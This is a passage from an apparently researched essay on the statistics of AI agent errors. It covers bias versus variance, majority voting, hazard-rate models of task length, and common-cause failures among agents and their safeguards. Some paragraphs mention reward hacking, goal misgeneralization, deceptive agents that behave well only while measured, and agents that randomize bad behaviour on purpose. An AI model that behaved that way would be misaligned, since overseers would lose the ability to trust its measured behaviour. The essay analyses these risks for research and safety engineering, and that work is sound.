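where x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each read the current position as a string of digits, wrote out the next step, and went on from its own output for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended closer to the target, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The networks always wrote the likeliest next digit, however, so the variance came from their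 4,096 starting points and not from chance. From the same starting point, a network would miss in exactly the same way again.

The team takes its results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to have. In its example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

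Badly specified objectives are a large exception. A model can be biased because it misses its training objective, or because that objective was not what people wanted. Answer keys and unit tests leave little room for the second kind of bias, and the team believes its tasks had no meaningful amount of it. Where the objective is badly specified, the team worries that this kind would come to dominate as capable models eliminate the other errors. It therefore recommends relatively more work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. Goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, would also count as bias if a test revealed it.

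### Objections and replies

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the share of a model's error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. It gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but that is no reason to think it couldn't coherently pursue a harmful goal. A member of the "Hot Mess" team replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

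The reply may be right about which kind of error is preferable, but estimating risk requires knowing how much of each kind there is. If an upgrade cuts bias² from 0.08 to 0.01 and variance from 0.02 to 0.01, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though both kinds of error have become rarer.

The post also argues that the paper confuses inability with propensity. The small networks in the synthetic task missed the target because they could not compute the steps well enough, which tells us little about a system that could hit the target but aims elsewhere. The team member answered that trends measured in small systems have often held in large ones and are a better guide than thought experiments. That supports extrapolating from the kind of error the team measured, but none of the experiments included an agent that had learned to hide a goal. The team member counts such an agent as a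 case of bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. In an exchange with another commenter, the post's author argued that deceptive agents could look friendly while anyone was measuring them.

An agent whose behaviour varies may still have a purpose. One commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomize. An agent may vary its bad behaviour deliberately, as a guard does by patrolling at random times.

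Other critics questioned the link between answer length and variance. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of a question's options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for all four. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model gave them, and comparing long and short answers to the same question would not rule this out.

For pass-or-fail tests, a commenter was wrong to call the finding trivial on the grounds that harder tasks produce more mistakes. Error-incoherence on these tests equals the average pass rate multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same test. If longer tasks only brought more failures, the pass rate would fall, and error-incoherence would fall with it. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose along with the error, so the runs must have agreed less about which tests they failed.

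Errors that look like variance may also have several causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up a fact it could have found with one tool call, or weigh its aims wrongly in an unusual situation. One critic proposed separating these causes by repeating the important information just before the decision, then offering the agent an explicit chance to ask for more, and seeing which failures disappear. Any failure that disappears depends on a specific condition, so it is a failure mode even if it looked like noise in the original runs.

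In the comments on the post, a team member agreed that "incoherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The team also toned down its blog post, which now describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. This is fair, because the clearest evidence that more capable systems make more varied errors comes from a small opinion survey and some tiny networks. The finding about length is much better supported, because it held for several models on very different tasks.

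### Repeated runs of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on length with the leading models of late 2026. The closest test is by Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, who used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. This allowed a comparison of each model with itself. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

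C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the model gave the particular wrong answer a. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15", C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4.

With reasoning switched on, C rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. It also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model got right less than half the time, from 37% to 14%. So these models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, but were more likely to repeat the ones they made.

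Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. This difference may explain why Althoubi's result seems to contradict the Hot Mess result. A model's wrong answers may become more alike when it reasons at all, then vary more again when it reasons for unusually long.

On longer tasks, agents repeat their outcomes more often than chance would predict, but not always. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks and reports that 31% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures. In that test, qwen3.7-max succeeded in 58.9% of its runs. If its runs were independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed all three times on about 20% of tasks. It did so on 50.7%, close to the 58.9% expected if each task had the same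 outcome in every run. With almost the same success rate, gemini-3.5-flash succeeded all three times on 42.5% of tasks, roughly midway between those two predictions.

The details of a failure varied more between runs. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it often carried out that step in another run of the same task. For 10 of the 12 models, this was true of more than half of the steps they left out.

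*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar mixture. An agent based on the model Sonnet passed 19.3% of individual runs. If each run independently had that chance of passing, the agent would pass all five runs on about one task in 3,700, but it did so on 12 of 87. It passed another 12 tasks in only some runs, so one run per task could not have shown which successes were dependable. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% across models tested on the same tasks.

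Even the strongest models' scores still vary between runs of the same task. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to work out a circuit by experimenting on its pins, and each agent attempts 18 tasks twice. The two scores differed by an average of 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. When agents were given the circuit's function as guidance, the gaps shrank to 11 and 7 points. Two weaker models had small gaps in both settings, but only because they scored close to zero every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) accounts for this effect by comparing an agent's variance with the largest variance possible at its level of accuracy.

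### What averaging and voting can repair

Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by drawing 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. In the example of the two agents, averaging ten answers would cut the varying agent's variance from 0.48 to 0.048 and leave its bias² at 0.12, but it would not reduce the repeating agent's error.

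A majority vote takes the most common answer instead of the average. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the votes come from one model. The varying agent's most common answer is right on every question, so a vote among 25 attempts would be right more than 98% of the time. The repeating agent would still get the same three questions wrong however many attempts it made.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model usually gives a wrong answer to a question and only occasionally the right one, voting discards the right answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for two small models, voting lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of 198 difficult GPQA questions. Their average accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points, because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026),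 a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, against 78.5 for a single run. On questions it got wrong, Gemini tended to misread the video in the same way in at least two of the three runs.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the limit exactly. Let q be the chance that a single attempt at a given question is right. As the number of votes grows, the share of questions on which the majority is wrong approaches

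P(q < ½),

the share of questions on which a single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. The correlation between attempts also limits how much each extra vote adds. If two attempts have correlation ρ, then n attempts give a vote share about as stable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.3, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) notes, eight attempts are worth only 2.6. An obvious remedy is to tell each voter to use a different strategy, but the same paper, on a mathematics competition, concludes that this does not work. Voting across different models is another option, though it helps only as far as those models do not share their errors.

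*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far off a single error rate can be. The paper examines votes among 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to GPQA questions. In three of four datasets, a statistical model that assumed the same accuracy on every question predicted that at most 0.6% of votes would go to a wrong answer, but the observed shares were between 42% and 60%.

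Zhang and colleagues then simulated votes in which each question had its own accuracy and its own common wrong answers, but repeated answers to a question were otherwise independent. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement within wrong votes on GPQA, and nearly all of it for five open-weight models. Independence was therefore a good assumption for repeated answers to one question, at least in the open-weight models. The serious mistake was to give every question the same error rate, which ATHEANA's sum over contexts avoids.

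Disagreement between runs can at least serve as a warning. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of a task, and inconsistency predicted failure. But an error that repeats in every run gives no such warning. Althoubi describes work by Tan and colleagues, who collected questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample. A standard detector based on disagreement did slightly worse than chance at identifying these errors.

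Voting also requires attempts that can be discarded without consequences. An agent can write 25 versions of a program and keep one, but it can't do the same with bank transfers, because each one moves money.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. If each move had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a perfect run would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

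MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent, which sees only the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. It has to return one move and the position that results. A confused agent therefore can't pass its confusion on, except through a wrong position. For each move the system keeps asking new agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

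pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1%, the whole solution would be correct about 34% of the time if the winning answer needed a lead of three votes, and 99% of the time if it needed a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps the method affordable. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

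The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the team tried to get close to that. When they ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of around one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and if the agent always repeated its mistakes, the same moves would have gone wrong in both runs. The team also had the system discard any response that was too long or badly formatted, because they thought both were signs of a confused agent. Responses of more than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong around 10% of the time.

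Discarding long or badly formatted responses barely changed the average error rate. Its main benefit was to reduce repeated errors. If all moves had the same error rate, at most one or two of the million should have had wrong answers in both of their first two votes. Many more did when long responses were allowed and a program repaired bad formatting.

Even with these precautions, one move needed 18 votes. The sample wrong answers the team published for step 10,241 all contain the same error: the agents mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were much harder than others that looked just like them. For such moves, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky phrasing cannot mislead every agent.

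The right answer was still the most common one at step 10,241, so voting eventually selected it. If agents had instead been wrong 60% of the time at a single move, always with the same wrong answer, the average error rate over the million moves would have risen by less than one in a million, but the chance of a perfect solution would have dropped to 23%. Requiring a lead of ten votes would have lowered that chance to under 2%. A trial on 10,000 random moves would have had a 99% chance of missing that move.

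## How the chance of failure changes over a long task

MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent, so one agent's confusion rarely affects the next. Most agents work on a task from start to finish and keep a growing record of everything they have read and done. Their errors tend to vary more between runs as that record grows, but this doesn't necessarily mean that errors become more likely. The random-error model assumes that the five-hundredth action is no more likely to fail than the fifth.

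Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifetimes, uses two quantities to describe how the chance of failure changes. The survival curve S(t) is the chance that a run has not yet failed after a length t of the task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch, given success so far. If 100 runs begin, 80 get through the first hour, and 60 get through the second, then 20 runs fail in each hour, but the hazard rises from 20% to 25% because only 80 runs were left at the start of the second hour.

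### The half-life model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's first results, from March 2025, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. Agents did worse on longer tasks, and Ord explained the decline by assuming only that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human time.

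Suppose the hazard is λ per hour. Divide a task of t hours into n equal steps, each with a chance λt/n of failure. The random-error model gives a chance of (1 − λt/n)^n that every step succeeds, and this approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get smaller. Hence

S(t) = e^(−λt) = (½)^(t/h),

where h = ln 2/λ is the half-life, as for a radioactive substance. The half-life is also the agent's 50% horizon. Each further h of human time halves the chance of success, however far the agent has already come.

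Under the half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The horizon for a success rate p, meaning the task length at which the agent succeeds at that rate, is ln p/ln ½ times the 50% horizon. For 80% this ratio is 0.32, or roughly a third, because the chance of completing three stretches at 80% each is 0.8³, or 51%. METR estimated the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes. The model predicts 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

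The half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

People, by contrast, did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give only 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it.)

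### Hamilton's fits and Ord's retraction

Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard implausible, since few things that live or wear out have one. The next simplest model in survival analysis is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

in which s sets the scale and κ, the shape parameter, sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1). At κ = 1 it is constant, and the curve is Ord's. Above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, as it does for a newborn child who has survived the first dangerous weeks.

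Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time the length already covered doubles, and with κ at 0.37 it drops by 35%. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but their κ was not lower.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

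The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the half-life model gives a 6% chance of success on a four-hour task, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives 20%. On a six-minute task, the half-life model gives 93% and the Weibull curve 84%. An agent with a falling hazard is therefore better at very long tasks than its half-life suggests, and worse at short ones.

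Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with the one METR uses, the log-logistic curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is again the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Each fitted better for seven of 14 models. Hamilton warned, too, that in these data the length of a task is hard to separate from its difficulty, and this turns out to be the weak point of the whole inference.

### Why a falling curve cannot settle the matter

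METR's success rates show how often runs passed, but not when the others went wrong. The rates at one hour and ten hours also come from different tasks. Nobody has directly observed the hazard falling during a task. Hamilton and Ord inferred that it falls from how success rates decline as tasks get longer, but a hazard that stays constant within each task can produce the same curve if some tasks are riskier per hour than others.

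Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The success rate at one hour is the average of e^(−0.1) and e^(−1), which is 64%. At ten hours it is the average of e^(−1) and e^(−10), or 18%. A single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict 0.64^10, or about 1%, at ten hours.

The average hazard falls from 0.55 an hour at the start to 0.36 after one hour and 0.10 after ten, but only because more of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. Those tasks account for 71% of surviving runs after one hour and practically all of them after ten. An analyst who sees only the averages will wrongly conclude that the hazard on each task falls.

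Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty and each has a Weibull hazard with the same κ, the observed curve sets a lower limit on κ but no upper limit. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that κ within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard may be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the leading agents.

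The explanation makes no difference to predicting success on a task drawn at random, because the curve is the same. It matters a great deal when deciding whether to split a ten-hour task into ten pieces and give each to a fresh agent. Fresh starts reduce the risk if the hazard rises during a task, have no effect if it is constant, and increase the risk if it really falls.

### What repeated runs add

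Running an agent several times on the same task can help tell the two explanations apart. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one does.) If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 54%. The agent's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

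If every one-hour task in the example had the same 64% success rate, the agent would succeed twice on 40% of them. In the mixture it succeeds twice on 48%, because the easier tasks supply most of the double successes. A pass^2 above the square of the success rate therefore suggests that the tasks differ in difficulty.

In METR's data, an AI model that attempts the same task several times usually gets the same result each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks, most of which METR had run several times with each model. In 83% of these sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task, and the runs were otherwise independent.

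Nguyen and Fithian also question human time as a measure of how much work an agent has to do. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. If we read this as a survival curve, it would mean that agents run almost no risk of failing between the 2-minute and 30-minute marks of human work, then begin to fail again. More plausibly, the half-hour tasks in METR's collection happen to suit AI models.

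Tasks differ in hazard, but the hazard could also change within each task. Comparing two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a two-hour task tests this. At a constant hazard λ, the probability that both one-hour runs succeed is e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = e^(−2λ), which is also the probability that the two-hour run succeeds. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds on average over any mixture of hazards. In the example, both probabilities are 48%. If the hazard rises during a task, both short runs succeeding is more likely than the long run succeeding, because neither short run reaches the more dangerous second hour. If the hazard falls, the long run is more likely to succeed.

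Zhao turns this comparison into a measurement by finding how many times as long a task must be for single runs to succeed as rarely as pairs did at the original length. In the Weibull model, this ratio is 2^(1/κ). A ratio of 2 means the hazard is constant, a higher ratio means it falls over the task, and a lower ratio means it rises.

No agent's 95% interval lay wholly above 2 in any of the main analyses of METR's two public data releases, so the repeated runs give no support to a falling hazard. For the five strongest agents in the older release, the evidence points the other way. Their estimated ratios ranged from 1.18 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 1.35 for Claude Opus 4.5, and all five intervals lay entirely below 2. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for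 succeeding once. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

This result depends on several assumptions, including that repeated runs are independent given the task. If the agent's word choices barely vary, or a server fault spoils a whole batch of runs, the runs will agree for reasons unrelated to the hazard, and this agreement will look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, which gave the five ratios above. This removes the effect of faults that affect one batch, but not of faults that affect them all.

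The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's log-logistic curve must describe the success rates correctly. Results from the newer release may depend on how METR determined the length of tasks. In the basic analysis, nine of the ten strongest agents had intervals wholly below 2, but none did when Zhao dropped tasks whose length an expert had estimated and kept only those that people had been timed completing.

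Reading κ as a change within a task requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. This assumption is the hardest to check, and METR's data cannot test it because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a ratio below 2 means only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need. Zhao suggests running agents on nested portions of the same task, which would settle the question directly.

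Near-perfect agreement between runs could also arise if an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others. Both runs in a pair would then succeed exactly as often as a single run does, and the ratio would be 1. Such an agent's hazard is zero until it reaches a part of the task it cannot do, where it is certain to fail. It fails because that part triggers a failure mode, not because of wear or accumulation earlier in the task, and longer tasks are more likely to contain such a trigger.

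### Errors that breed errors

Experimenters can measure the hazard directly by scoring every step of a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free by turn 15.

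The team scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake did not count again. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the task went on, which means the hazard was rising.

Accuracy might fall over a long task because a longer record is harder to work with, whatever it contains, or because earlier mistakes in the record make the model more likely to make new ones. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

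Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. The largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

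Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Since the leading agents now reason before they act, self-conditioning in this form is mainly a problem for small or fast models.

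Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that different kinds of error can have different rates within a single run. Serval gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to number it, add two figures and say whether its code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the model made no numbering errors, and it made addition errors at a fairly steady rate of about 0.4% a step. Its error rate in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.2% a step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

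The chance of failure at each step rose because the later steps were harder, not because the model became worse at the same job. It missed repeats of recent codes no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from repeats of codes it had last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which can occur only late in a run, and from new codes that it mistook for old ones.

Serval also planted a single error by adding ten to the record number in the model's previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true number preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, typically after one step. This differs from self-conditioning because the model counted correctly from a false starting point. But anyone who tallied wrong answers would count the one planted mistake as dozens of errors.

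Agents that use tools can also copy their own failures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small language models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It traces much of the problem to the failed call, which stays in the record word for word. Replacing the call with a description that kept the diagnosis removed 76% of the effect.

All of these involved artificial tasks or small models. The best evidence for agents on realistic tasks comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected 2,518 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. They used labels that marked each step as right or wrong to measure how often one error follows another.

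| Type of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The two columns would be equal under the random-error model. But Rahman and colleagues observed these runs without planting the errors, so the mixture problem applies here too. An agent on a task beyond its ability will make many mistakes, and they will follow one another even if none causes the next. Sinha and Serval showed, by planting errors, that one mistake can cause another, but nobody knows how much of the difference in the table this explains.

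Clustering of this kind can leave more runs free of error than independent errors would at the same overall rate. If each step depends only on the one before, the software figures in the table imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average for the software tasks, would have a 25% chance of containing no errors. With clustering the chance is 42%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The runs that do go wrong contain more errors and may do correspondingly more damage.

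Recovery matters as much as the first mistake. The half-life model assumes that any failed subtask makes the whole task fail, but agents in these runs still solved the task in 30.5% of the cases where they made a mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. On software tasks, agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. On computer-use tasks, they usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The same agent may therefore have a different effective hazard in different environments, depending on whether something checks its work.

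### Forecasts of 99% and 99.9% reliability

A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices will not accept a 50% success rate. The half-life model offered a convenient way to forecast when agents would reach higher success rates. Under the model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about a seven-hundredth. If horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, agents reach 99% on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%, and 99.9% about six years after.

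These delays depend heavily on the shape of the curve. With a Weibull curve and κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/54,000 of it, so the delays become roughly six and nine years. A faster trend would shorten them. METR (2026) notes that horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, and that rate, a doubling every three and a half months, would halve each delay.

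Measuring the middle of the curve better would not remove the uncertainty. Suppose we know that an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is two and a half hours. Three curves pass exactly through both points, and the half-life curve comes close.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life (80% horizon of 3.2 hours) | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 6.1 minutes | 36 seconds |
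| Weibull, κ = 0.82 | 3.4 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Log-logistic with a ceiling of 99.5% | 3.2 minutes | None |

The last curve assumes that the agent fails one time in 200 however easy the task is, so its success rate never reaches 99.9%. METR (2026) tried such a ceiling, along with the Weibull curve and several others, and found that most predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well. Fitting the curves to real data can produce wider gaps than those in the table. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, and Hamilton finds a hundredfold difference at 99.9%.

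Failures on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on these fits. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and the fit flattens the whole curve to account for those failures. When METR treated every run by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

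METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its entire collection contains. Even 300 successes without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of 1%. Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because in 83% of the sets of runs every run had the same result, and another run usually repeats it.

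The tasks also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them are broken or have a wrong answer key, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every agent will be zero.

Even if a forecast of 99% reliability is correct, the failures could be spread evenly across tasks or fall on the same tasks every time. An agent that fails 1% of the time on every task has a pass^100 score of 37%, while one that always fails on the same 1% of tasks scores 99%.

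## Errors shared by copies and by different models

If an agent always fails on the same 1% of tasks, having a second copy check its work will not help with any of them. Engineers encountered this problem when they began adding backup components to safety systems, and they have a simple way to calculate its effect.

### Common causes and the beta factor

A nuclear plant may have three pumps when it needs only one. The spares protect the plant only if whatever stops the first pump doesn't also stop the others. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), a common-cause failure requires both a cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. If one crew follows the bad procedure on all three pumps, the shared crew and procedure are the coupling factors.

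Components that share a cause of failure need not break in the same way. In an example from the NRC, poor control of procedures leaves one valve with a wrongly set limit switch, and the same weakness could leave a second valve with badly installed packing. Finding the second valve's switch correctly set therefore does not show that the first failure was a one-off. The agency's analysts also do not lower the estimated chance of a common failure because a spare worked when tested. If they gave credit for every success, any incident that stopped short of core damage would appear to have carried no risk.

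Coupling factors are common among AI agents. Copies of an agent share a model, and usually their instructions and tools as well. Agents built on different models may still use the same tool, read the same document or have learned from much of the same text. One misleading line in a tool's manual could lead one agent to delete the wrong file and another to send a payment twice.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on this. Let Q be the total chance that a component fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. Then

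chance of failing alone = (1 − β)Q,

chance that the whole group fails together = βQ.

The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) suggests a β of 0.1, or some other cautious value, for a first screening. Analysts model clearly identifiable causes, such as a shared power supply, separately, so β covers only the rest. β varies much less than a failure rate does from one type of component to another, so a value estimated for one type is easier to reuse for another. Nobody has shown that β is similarly stable across AI agents.

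### When every safeguard has to fail

Suppose a company puts three automatic checks between an agent and its bank account, and each check misses 1% of bad payments. A bad payment gets through only if all three miss it. If they fail independently, the chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. With β at 0.1, it is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007,

or about one in 1,000. Sharing a tenth of the failures makes the result a thousand times worse, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

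In the beta-factor model, a fourth check makes almost no difference, though it would reduce the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent. Halving either β or each check's miss rate halves the risk. The company would have to reduce β to about one in 10,000 for common causes to add no more risk than independent failures.

In this model, a common cause always disables the whole group, which is often too pessimistic. The NRC found the model reasonably accurate for up to three or four components and increasingly pessimistic for larger groups. A refinement called the multiple Greek letter model adds γ, the chance that a cause shared by two components also affects a third. If γ is 0.5, the three checks all miss about one bad payment in 2,000, which is half the earlier figure but still 500 times the result for independent checks.

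### When one failure is enough

In other cases a single failure does the damage. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per day of publishing the customer database. One leak is as bad as many, because the data are then public. If the agents fail independently, the chance of a leak on a given day is

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5%.

If every leak comes from one cause that affects all the copies, there is a 0.01% chance that they all leak, and otherwise none does. In both cases, one agent leaks every ten days on average.

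Between these extremes, the two kinds of risk respond very differently to the same amount of sharing.

| Event | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared by all | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks miss a bad payment | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| At least one of 1,000 agents leaks | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| More than 50 of 1,000 agents leak | Practically zero | 0.001% | 0.01% |

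The random-error model therefore understates the risk of any harm that requires several failures together, such as every safeguard missing the same error or more errors in a day than the staff can reverse. It overstates the chance that a fleet will produce at least one error. When copies share a tenth of their failures, the model understates by a factor of 1,000 the risk that all three checks miss the same error, but overstates the risk of the leak by only about a tenth. It would seriously overstate the chance of at least one error only if copies shared most of their failures.

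### Whether different models make the same mistakes

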